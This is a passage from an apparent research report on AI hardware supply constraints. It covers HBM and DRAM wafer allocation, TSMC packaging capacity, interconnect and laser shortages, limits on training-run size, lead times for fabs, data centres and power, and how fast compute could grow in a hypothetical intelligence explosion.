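Neither could happen in practice, because AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a projection that data centres would take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. If that share applies to DRAM bits, the other 30%, or about 26% of the wafers, goes to phones, PCs, cars and everything else. The table shows what diverting different amounts would yield, starting from the level of late 2026.

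| Wafers diverted to HBM | HBM output, as a multiple of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Half of those used outside data centres | 1.6 |
| All of those used outside data centres | 2.2 |
| All DRAM wafers | 4.5 |

Taking all the DRAM wafers used outside data centres would stop the production of new phones and PCs, so something like the first row is a more realistic limit. The planned increase from 22% to 30% of wafers already accounts for more than half of the gain in that row. Some buyers of ordinary DRAM expect severe shortages as a result. The chief executive of Apacer, which assembles memory modules, said that supplies to such companies could fall by more than 70% in 2027 (Uko 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). This is one executive's forecast for one group of buyers, so it doesn't imply a similar fall in total DRAM production.

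HBM production also needs stacking lines as well as wafers, and Sean notes that these lines are growing far more slowly than prices. A maker that diverted wafers faster than it could stack the dies would produce less ordinary DRAM without producing more HBM.

Memory makers do not always want to divert wafers to HBM. If a bit of HBM uses three times as much wafer as a bit of server DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in data centres, it has to sell for about three times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, used to sell for four to five times as much as server DDR5. In late 2025, TrendForce expected the gap to narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026, and some makers were moving capacity back to DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. By the first quarter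 of 2026, a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue than a wafer of server DDR5.

HBM prices had not kept up with ordinary DRAM prices because makers usually set them once a year, while DRAM prices rose every quarter. Part of the 122% increase in HBM prices expected in 2027 will therefore only restore makers' incentive to produce it. AI developers' demand for HBM will also compete for wafers with their own demand for server memory and with demand for phone memory.

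### How much supply responds to price

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises for each 1% rise in price, over a stated period. TrendForce forecasts that in 2027 the price of HBM will rise by 122% and output by roughly 50–80%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.7 over one year. The real response to price is probably weaker. Makers planned much of the expansion before agreeing on the new prices, and some of the price increase reflects a shift to HBM4, a better and more expensive product.

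More money would help increase the supply of memory, but slowly. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that major customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. But TrendForce expects little effective new DRAM capacity before 2028, because makers lack cleanroom space and face long waits for equipment. SK Hynix also says that more factories don't increase supply proportionally, because HBM takes more resources to make and fitting more bits on a wafer is getting harder.

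Better yields could help sooner because they require no new buildings. In the earlier illustration, raising each layer's chance of working from 98% to 99.5% would produce 20% more good stacks from the same wafers. AI might well help, since finding the causes of defects depends heavily on analysing data. But SK Hynix says its HBM4 yields are already above its original target, so there may be less to gain.

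If makers diverted half of the DRAM wafers used outside data centres and achieved that 20% improvement, HBM output would rise to about 1.9 times its late-2026 level. Diverting all of those wafers would raise it to about 2.6 times that level. Either would be a one-time gain, and it would reach AI developers only as new chips came into use. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months would have to run almost entirely on memory already in data centres.

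## How interconnect limits chips and training clusters

AI chips constantly exchange data with their memory and with each other. Scarce interconnect can reduce the number of chips the industry makes, and slow interconnect can reduce the number that can usefully work on one model. The table shows the main connections for Nvidia's B300 chip in a rack of 72. Each is roughly a tenth as fast as the one above it.

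| Connection | Speed per chip | What carries the data | Main makers | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to memory | 8 TB/s | Silicon wiring inside the package | TSMC | Packaging capacity |
| Chip to chip within a rack | 0.9 TB/s each way | Copper cables and switch chips | Nvidia, with dies from TSMC | Advanced wafers |
| Rack to rack | 0.1 TB/s each way | Optical transceivers, fibre and switches | Nvidia and Broadcom for switches; Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric for lasers | Lasers |

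Connections between sites also use lasers and fibre, and their speed depends on how much fibre the owner installs or rents.

### How quickly TSMC expanded packaging

Advanced packaging was the main limit on AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were then using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, so they could not get more by outbidding other industries. TSMC expanded capacity during 2025, the four companies' share fell to roughly 80–85%, and memory became the tighter limit.

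TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures for 2023–2025 are estimates that Epoch AI took from SemiWiki and TrendForce. The 2026 forecast comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The 2027 forecast is market talk reported by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

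| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 (forecast) | at least 200,000 | 1.5-fold or more |

Packaging capacity rose almost fivefold in two years, which is very fast for chip manufacturing, partly because packaging is cheap compared with making the dies. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief said that packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined would get 10–20% ($6–13 billion) of a capital budget of $60–64 billion. Advanced production processes get 70–80%.

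Other companies can also do some of the packaging. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (2025) reports that TSMC is sending simpler products to outside companies such as ASE. TrendForce estimated that these companies would add capacity for 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000.

Expectations of demand also affected how much capacity TSMC planned. In late 2024, TechPowerUp relayed a report that TSMC might reach 140,000–150,000 wafers a month in 2026. By June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast only 88,000 for the end of 2026, because it expected Nvidia's shipments to grow more slowly. Six months later, industry estimates were back up to 120,000–130,000. Some of this swing may reflect differences between forecasters, but it suggests that TSMC could have expanded faster in 2025 if it had been more certain of demand.

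Even so, packaging could not expand fast enough to help much in a very short intelligence explosion. Chen reported that new equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC would then have to install and test it. A six-month explosion would have to rely on capacity TSMC had already ordered. A three-year explosion could benefit from several times as much packaging, if the supply of memory and processor dies grew to match.

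### Packaging in 2026

Packaging remained scarce in 2026 despite the expansion. By December 2025, customers had again booked all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

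However, packaging was probably no longer the tightest limit. Investors cited by TrendForce in June estimated that packaging supply was about 20% short of demand and expected the gap to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. SK Hynix's customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* also describes the main constraints shifting from packaging and power to advanced dies and memory.

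Prices show a similar pattern. A CoWoS wafer sold for about $10,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). If a wafer yields 12 to 16 large packages, each costs roughly $600–850. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* said TSMC might raise prices by up to 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed this. That would add at most about $170 per chip, while the memory for a chip with 288 gigabytes may cost $4,700 more in 2027 than in 2026. Chip designers could easily pay the increase for packaging, but a higher price would not by itself make equipment arrive sooner.

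Counting wafers also overstates how many more chips TSMC can package, because packages are getting bigger. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said the company was mass-producing packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 16 of these, and at most five of the 14-reticle packages that TSMC is developing. Each larger package holds more computing power, so computing power per wafer falls much less than the number of chips per wafer.

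Square packages also waste space at the edge of a round wafer. TSMC therefore plans to use rectangular panels, with pilot production in mid-2027. TrendForce expects Nvidia to be the first customer, with full-scale production between 2028 and 2029.

Packaging lines are already full, so doubling the supply of memory would not double chip output. Designers could put more memory in each chip, but manufacturers could package only slightly more chips. Adding packaging lines would not be enough either. I-Connect007 reports that TrendForce found the shortage has spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials.

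### Links within a rack

A large model does not fit on one chip, so several chips share the work of each layer. They must swap partial results before starting the next layer, so they do this many times for every token. Nvidia's H100 servers link eight chips at high speed, while its newer racks link 72. Larger groups can run bigger models quickly, or run the same model with more room for KV caches.

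Copper cables can carry the signals over such short distances. The switch chips that connect the cables are probably harder to obtain. Epoch AI lists networking chips among the products that use leading-edge wafers, so switches can compete with AI processors for TSMC's advanced capacity. Expanding that capacity would help the supply of both.

### Lasers between racks

At these speeds, electrical signals fade after a few metres of copper, so data travel between racks as light. An optical transceiver at each end of a fibre converts electrical signals into light and back. Silicon can guide light but produces it very poorly, so the transceivers' lasers use another semiconductor, indium phosphide.

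Indium phosphide lasers are in short supply. In July 2026, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the company's shipments were more than 30% below customers' needs and that the gap had grown since the previous quarter, according to Xu's Chinese report, *InP短缺将比内存更严峻*. In late November, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described supply as tightly constrained.

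Hurlston predicted that the shortage would become worse than the one in memory. By Lumentum's own figures, that had not happened, since Lumentum ships almost 70% of what its customers want, a larger share than SK Hynix does. Hurlston also has an interest in encouraging customers to order early.

Laser supply is growing quickly. TrendForce estimates that makers will double their combined capacity for the two main types of laser in 2026, to about 50.7 million a month (Semiconductor Today, *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*). Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric account for 55% of that capacity. James (2026) reported in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* that Nvidia has invested $2 billion in each of Lumentum and Coherent, which hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity.

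Laser makers could also make more lasers per wafer by using larger wafers. Most indium phosphide wafers are 2 to 4 inches across, compared with 12 inches for silicon, and Coherent is moving to 6 inches. A 6-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 4-inch one.

Using fewer lasers would also ease the shortage. Nvidia says its newest optical switches need a quarter as many per port, because they put the optical parts next to the switch chip. If every port used this design, the doubled laser capacity could serve eight times as many ports. But these switches need powerful lasers that are harder to make, and Xu notes that SemiAnalysis considers lasers for closely integrated optics especially scarce. The gain will therefore be less than eightfold for some time.

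### Why one training run needs fast links

To train a model on many chips, developers usually make many copies of it. Each copy processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, the change to each weight that would improve the model's predictions on that text. The copies then add up their gradients and all make the same changes to their weights before the next step.

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show how much data this takes. Adding up one number from each of N copies takes at least N − 1 messages before any copy has the full sum, and then another N − 1 to send the result to the other copies. The total is 2(N − 1) messages, or almost two per copy when N is large.

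A model with a trillion weights has a trillion gradients, which take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so each copy of the model has to receive about 4 terabytes at every training step. This takes 40 seconds over one link of 100 gigabytes per second. If each copy runs on 1,000 chips, each with its own link, every chip receives 4 gigabytes and the exchange takes 0.04 seconds.

Adding copies shortens the calculation, because each copy has less text to process, but it does not shorten the exchange. Suppose each step uses 4 million tokens, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak at this precision.

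| Chips | Copies of the model | Calculation per step | Exchange per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 6 s | 0.04 s |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.06 s | 0.04 s |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.006 s | 0.04 s |

Chips can exchange gradients while they calculate, so even a million chips might lose little time, but ten million would spend about 85% of their time waiting. This example leaves out the partial results that chips within each copy of the model have to exchange. Including them would increase the waiting.

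A larger batch would give each chip more work between exchanges. But the gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, and beyond a point called the critical batch size, the estimate is accurate enough that adding more text to each step does little good. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a thousand times as much compute could use a batch only about three times as large.

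### The limits estimated in 2024

Using this reasoning, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on the hardware of the time, searching for the best way to divide the work. In runs larger than about 2 × 10^28 operations, each chip in a cluster of H100 servers did less than 80% of the useful work that a single chip could sustain. This limit was roughly a hundred times the size of the largest training run at the time. Training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year, so developers would have reached the limit in about 2027.

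Past this limit, developers can still train larger models by adding chips, but they get less from each one. Latency, the delay before even the smallest message or calculation finishes, sets an absolute limit because layers and training steps have to run one after another. With 100 blocks of layers and four delays of 9 microseconds in each block, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

Three months allows about 2.2 billion such steps, or 9 × 10^15 tokens at 4 million tokens per step. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per weight, the largest model that could finish training in that time, however many chips were used, would have about 440 trillion weights and take about 2 × 10^31 operations to train.

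Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. The table shows the largest efficient run for a dense model.

| Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 |
| Every chip linked at the speed used within a server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

Larger batches could raise the limit further. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the critical batch size grew with roughly the cube root of compute. That result would raise the limit for standard H100 servers to 3 × 10^33 operations, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this rather optimistic. They also noted that a run of 10^30 operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices, so developers might run out of money before reaching the limit.

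These limits are uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100, mainly because small errors in the inputs greatly change the results. The simulation also assumes that chips never fail, which makes its results somewhat optimistic.

### What newer hardware has changed

The paper includes a simpler formula that treats each server or rack as one large chip. For H100 servers, it gives a limit of about 2 × 10^28 operations, the same as the simulation. For racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, each with 50 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other racks, the limit is about 2 × 10^29. B300 racks have twice that bandwidth between racks, which raises the limit to about 3 × 10^30, where latency becomes the constraint instead of bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth helps so much because, in the formula, the limit set by bandwidth grows with the fourth power of bandwidth.

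Actual clusters are still well below these limits. If the computing capacity of the largest data centre has kept doubling every seven months since August 2024, it reached about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2026. Running at 40% of peak speed, a data centre of that size could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in three months, a quarter of the 2024 limit for H100 servers.

In an intelligence explosion, however, developers would want to train models much faster than in three months. Halving the length of a run halves the compute it can use on the same chips, but reduces the largest efficient run to a quarter. Below a certain length, a run on the whole site becomes inefficient:

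| Hardware at the site | Shortest efficient run |
|---|---|
| H100 servers | about three weeks |
| GB200 racks | about two days |
| B300 racks | about four hours |

These times are as uncertain as the limits, so the shortest run on B300 racks could take a week or more. But they suggest that interconnect is not why training takes about three months, and that developers using the newest hardware could make runs much shorter before interconnect became a serious obstacle. Developers could also divide the site's chips between several shorter runs instead of using them all for one.

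A single training run can also use more than one site. Distance adds little delay, since light travels 1,000 kilometres through fibre in about 5 milliseconds. Bandwidth matters more. Suppose the trillion-weight model trains on 100,000 chips divided between two sites. Each site can add up its own gradients and then send the 2-terabyte total to the other. Sending it in the 0.6 seconds that the calculation takes requires about 3.3 terabytes per second in each direction, or 34 optical ports of 800 gigabits per second. One of Nvidia's large optical switches has 512 such ports, although long-distance connections need more expensive equipment. Training methods that exchange data less often would need less bandwidth.

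### Small experiments and separate AI workers

If a lab runs a thousand experiments on a thousand chips each, it needs fast links within each group of chips but almost none between groups. The interconnect limits on a single training run therefore matter much less for small experiments than for near-frontier ones.

Automated researchers need even less bandwidth between groups. The chips that run one copy of a model have to be close together, but separate copies can work together by exchanging text. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. At four bytes per token, that is 76 terabytes of text, which a single link of 100 gigabytes per second could carry in about 13 minutes. Moving an AI worker from one rack to another takes more data, because its KV cache has to move too. But the 265-megabyte cache in Epoch AI's example, which holds 8,000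 tokens of input, would cross such a link in less than 3 milliseconds.

A developer short of lasers could therefore leave some racks with slow connections and use those racks to run small experiments or automated researchers. Packaging has no similar workaround, because every leading AI chip needs it, whatever the chip is used for.

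## How long fabs, power and data centres take to build

Ending a shortage of memory or processors eventually requires more space in chip factories, known as fabs. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years to go from a firm investment decision to production.

Construction accounts for a little more than half of the time it takes to bring a new fab into production. US fabs took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, and TSMC expected about three years for its site in Arizona. The owner also needs permits, and after construction it must install the machines and raise the share of working chips to a profitable level. US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected them to cause less delay now.

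Adding new machines to an existing fab takes about two years. ASML delivers its lithography machines 12 to 18 months after an order, and installing them and improving yields takes the rest of the time.

New memory fabs are also slow to build. *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"* (Park, 2026), a Korean report on a National Assembly seminar, quotes Dan Kim of TechInsights as saying that adding fabs takes more than three years. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four memory fabs in southwestern South Korea, where the government wants to prepare the industrial site within five years. If the companies started building only after that, they would produce the first memory in about eight years, but they may be able to start on part of the site earlier.

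Data centres take less time to build. The largest sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which describes Epoch AI's satellite-based map of them.

| What a company needs | Typical lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips from existing production | About half a year | Epoch AI, 2025 |
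| Packaging equipment | At least seven to nine months, plus installation | Chen, 2026 |
| Lithography machines | 12–18 months | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| One of the very largest data centres | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | GlobeSt, 2026 |
| More capacity in an existing fab | About 2 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Large power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
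| New memory fab | More than 3 years, or longer on an unprepared site | Park, 2026 |
| New leading-edge logic fab | 4–5 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |

The figure for power plants is optimistic. The largest American plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI chose the low end because it expected demand from AI to remove some of the usual obstacles.

### Data centres

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images or permits. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after builders finish the roof, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. It often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on the building, and the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

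According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. One of the fastest is xAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's record begins at the end of February 2025, with no chips running. By mid-October the site had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and by April 2026 about 560,000.

Large data centres usually open in stages, so a site's completion date is a poor guide to when it becomes useful. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the construction time of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about two years. The site already had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, more than a year before it was due to reach a million.

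Installing the chips also takes time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first income from new hardware. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave had cut this to weeks by late 2025. If other owners did the same, the gap between chips sold and chips in use would shrink once, by a month or two's production.

### Electricity

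OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it uses. The next table combines its figures with Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity this power supported.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 1.1 kW |

OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. The company forecast internally that it would have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its power would grow about 2.5-fold a year, slightly more slowly than before.

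Single sites have grown nearly as fast. Epoch AI found in an earlier study that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold a year), and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year). Together, these rates imply that computing per watt improved by about 40% a year, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for leading chips.

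These gains affect whether power or chips will run short first. OpenAI added about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025 for about 1.36 million H100-equivalents, or just under 1 kilowatt each. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, each H100-equivalent installed in 2027 will need about half a kilowatt. The 50 gigawatts of data centres that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast for that year could hold about 100 million of them. Chipmakers would add fewer, about 83 million if new capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 50 million if the memory shortage limited that growth to 50%.

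If the forecast is right, chips will be scarcer than power in 2027. Even with no improvement in efficiency since 2025, 50 gigawatts would be enough for the memory-limited case. But this is a worldwide total, and individual developers may still have to wait for a building to house their chips or for the power to run them.

A developer can get power from the grid or generate its own. Before connecting a large customer, a utility has to check that its lines and power stations can carry the load, and if they can't, the customer may have to wait for new ones. Generating power on site avoids that wait, but manufacturers build large gas turbines to order, so the developer may have to wait for turbines instead. Neither wait has a single typical length, because it depends on local spare capacity and on how early the developer applied or ordered.

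Finished sites show that some developers can get a gigawatt of power within about two years. But these sites are a biased sample, because developers build first where power is easy to get and may have secured it long before clearing the land. Later sites could wait longer, and a site that needs a new power plant would probably wait two to three years or more.

Local opposition could also slow construction. A press article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* describes protests in many American communities over electricity prices, water and the environment. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) warned that opposition and Democratic gains were creating new political risks for project approvals.

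This was barely visible in the total by the summer. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, summarised research from three firms that found construction still accelerating despite power and labour constraints and community opposition. Political resistance mainly threatens projects that don't yet have approval, so its effect on capacity would come a year or more later. Developers can also build elsewhere. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, is due to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

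### Whether larger projects take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI used its lead-time figures to argue that the growth of compute would soon slow. A company can rent a few hundred chips in days, but if it needs tens of thousands, it buys its own and waits about half a year. Hundreds of thousands of chips require a new data centre, and an investment of around $300 billion requires new fabs. As investment rises ten-thousandfold, from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time grows from almost nothing to four or five years, or roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase.

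Longer lead times do not necessarily slow growth. If a data centre takes three years to build instead of one, a company can start each one three years ahead and still open a larger one every year. Epoch AI's argument therefore also depends on the claim that investors won't commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion and see whether it makes money before deciding on the next. Each decision then has to wait for the previous project to open, so longer projects mean slower growth.

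Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion in mid-2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay this by only about two years, but Epoch AI let the delays accumulate from one expansion to the next, which pushed the date to about 2035. That would cut average growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

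xAI's two sites in Memphis fit the claim about lead times surprisingly well. xAI finished Colossus 1, with about 100,000 chips, in 122 days. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, 16 months after its record of the site began. About ten times the capacity took a year longer. However, this is one unusually fast builder, and Colossus 2 had nearly three times the original capacity of Colossus 1 running within eight months.

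Epoch AI's forecast for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, by contrast, moved earlier. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI expected the site in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project started. A year later, its data projected that the site would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. That date could slip, because Quartz (2026) still gave 2030 for the first 2 gigawatts, and Epoch AI expected the site to still have no working capacity in December 2026.

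The predicted slowdown in growth had not arrived by late 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Its spending had grown more slowly, 2.2-fold, in the year to mid-2025. Worldwide, new computing capacity was still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found some signs that this growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips goes on sale.

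Investors seem to have waited less than Epoch AI expected. AI developers' revenue grew very quickly, so investors could judge the returns from existing data centres without waiting for the next ones to open. Long-term contracts for memory also let suppliers start building before anyone knows how profitable the current expansion will be.

One or two years is a short test, though, because the accumulated delays would have their largest effect around 2030. Two developments in 2026 suggest that the argument may still prove right. The first is that memory makers can add little capacity before 2028 because they are short of cleanroom space. Epoch AI expected this kind of delay once AI outgrew existing fabs.

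The other is that investment is becoming harder to pay for out of profits. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. More of the money then has to come from lenders and investors, who may want to see returns first. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In November, however, SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecasts, partly because of tighter financing.

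Planned sites would also raise the record for the largest data centre a little more slowly than the trend. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no known site to pass the 1.1 million H100-equivalents of Colossus 2 until October 2027, when a Google site would reach 2 million. Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028, so the record would double about every ten months from July 2026. On the trend of doubling every seven months, the record would be about 5.5 million by then. Companies may still add to these plans, since some sites take little more than a year to build.

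### A forecast from April 2025

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast the supply of compute would grow. One example is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. It estimated that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and forecast that this total would grow 2.25-fold a year.

The table compares the forecast with later figures. The later figures for 2026 and 2027 are extrapolations, not counts.

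| End of year | Dean | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | About 7 million sold |
| 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, of which 12–16 million in use |
| 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million sold, if new capacity grows 2.5-fold |
| 2027 | 100 million | About 103 million sold if new capacity grows only 50% in 2027, or 135 million if it grows 2.5-fold again |

The forecast for 2025 was close, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total that is closer still, at 17.1 million. But this was partly because two errors offset each other. Dean's estimate for 2024 was too high, and the total tripled in 2025, when Dean had expected it to roughly double.

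The forecast for 2026 looks too low. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI was tracking in July had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That would imply a total of about 44 million, already more than Dean expected for the end of the year. This total is probably too high, because some of those sites were still under construction. Extrapolating the recent sales trend suggests that chipmakers had sold about 33 million by the end of June.

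Dean's forecast was probably too low because of a deduction for the difficulty of making newer chips. Dean expected supplies of packaging and HBM to double each year, then divided by 1.2 to account for this difficulty, which left growth of about 1.65-fold. Multiplying by an improvement of 1.35-fold a year in the chips themselves gave about 2.25-fold. Without the division by 1.2, the forecast would have been 2.7-fold, which is how much new capacity actually grew in 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold that year, close to the doubling Dean expected.

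Dean also thought a shortage of processor wafers was very unlikely before 2028. After that, wafer supply would limit growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year, but better chips would still let new computing capacity grow about 1.7-fold a year. But capacity on TSMC's most advanced production lines was already tight in 2026. If memory also limits growth in 2027, the world could still end that year close to Dean's 100 million, though the faster growth would have come earlier.

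Spending forecasts were also too low. Dean expected spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. By May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year.

Estimates of power differ much more. Dean forecast 15 gigawatts for the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, 29 a year later and 62 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI says the total in late 2025 was comparable to New York State's peak demand, about 31 gigawatts. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. It also counts chips when companies sell them, so its total includes some that were not yet running.

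According to Modern Power Systems, an earlier report by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimated that AI had about 5 gigawatts of power capacity in the United States and could pass 50 by 2030. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022. If the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI power capacity in late 2025, that share would put more than 20 in the United States. The 5-gigawatt estimate was probably too low, and the country may pass 50 gigawatts well before 2030.

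Most of these forecasts were too low, but they all covered a period when suppliers could expand by taking capacity from other products and filling existing buildings. That becomes harder as AI takes a larger share of the world's wafers, so the past errors are only weak evidence that forecasts for 2028 and later are also too low.

### What could arrive within a year

If an intelligence explosion began in January 2027, the world's stock of AI compute would roughly double that year, even with memory in short supply. The explosion would have little effect on that growth, because companies would already have ordered nearly all of the machines, memory and buildings needed for it.

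Chip output can still jump within a few months. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the gain came from a more powerful chip. But such a jump depends on packaging slots and memory that customers reserve well in advance.

The fastest way to make more AI chips than planned would be to divert wafers from phones and PCs. Turning a processor die into a finished chip takes about 16 weeks, and installation takes more time, so the extra chips would be in use around the middle of the year at the earliest.

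If diverting wafers raised chip output by half from July onwards, the world would have about 117 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year in the memory-limited case, instead of 103 million. Raising output this much would also require enough packaging and stacking capacity. A leading developer could gain far more than this increase of about 13% by renting a larger share of existing compute.

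Data centre construction is easier to speed up. A determined company can finish a large site in four months, as xAI did with Colossus 1, and a site that already has a roof needs about five more months of work. Developers could also bring forward projects that already have permits and power. But building faster would help only if there were chips to fill the buildings, and in 2027 chips are likely to be scarcer than buildings.

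An explosion lasting three years would leave much more time to build hardware. Lithography machines ordered in the first month could arrive by mid-2028 and reach full production in early 2029. Companies could build new data centres and many of the power plants to run them. The first new memory fabs might open near the end if they were built on prepared sites.

At the usual pace, new logic fabs would not be ready until 2031 or 2032. Even if AI halved the build time from the first day, a new fab would take more than two years. Fabs already under construction matter more for a short intelligence explosion, and their number depends on how much demand chipmakers expected several years earlier.

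## How far algorithms reduce the need for memory and bandwidth

Better algorithms can get more work out of memory already in data centres. In the earlier example, a chip wrote 2,000 tokens per second. At each step it read 100 gigabytes of weights and 50 KV caches of 2 gigabytes each. The table shows the chip's speed if every number takes half as many bytes, if the caches shrink to a tenth of their size, or both.

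| Change | Data read per step | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 GB | 2,000 |
| Half the bytes per number | 100 GB | 4,000 |
| KV caches a tenth of the size | 110 GB | 3,600 |
| Both | 55 GB | 7,300 |

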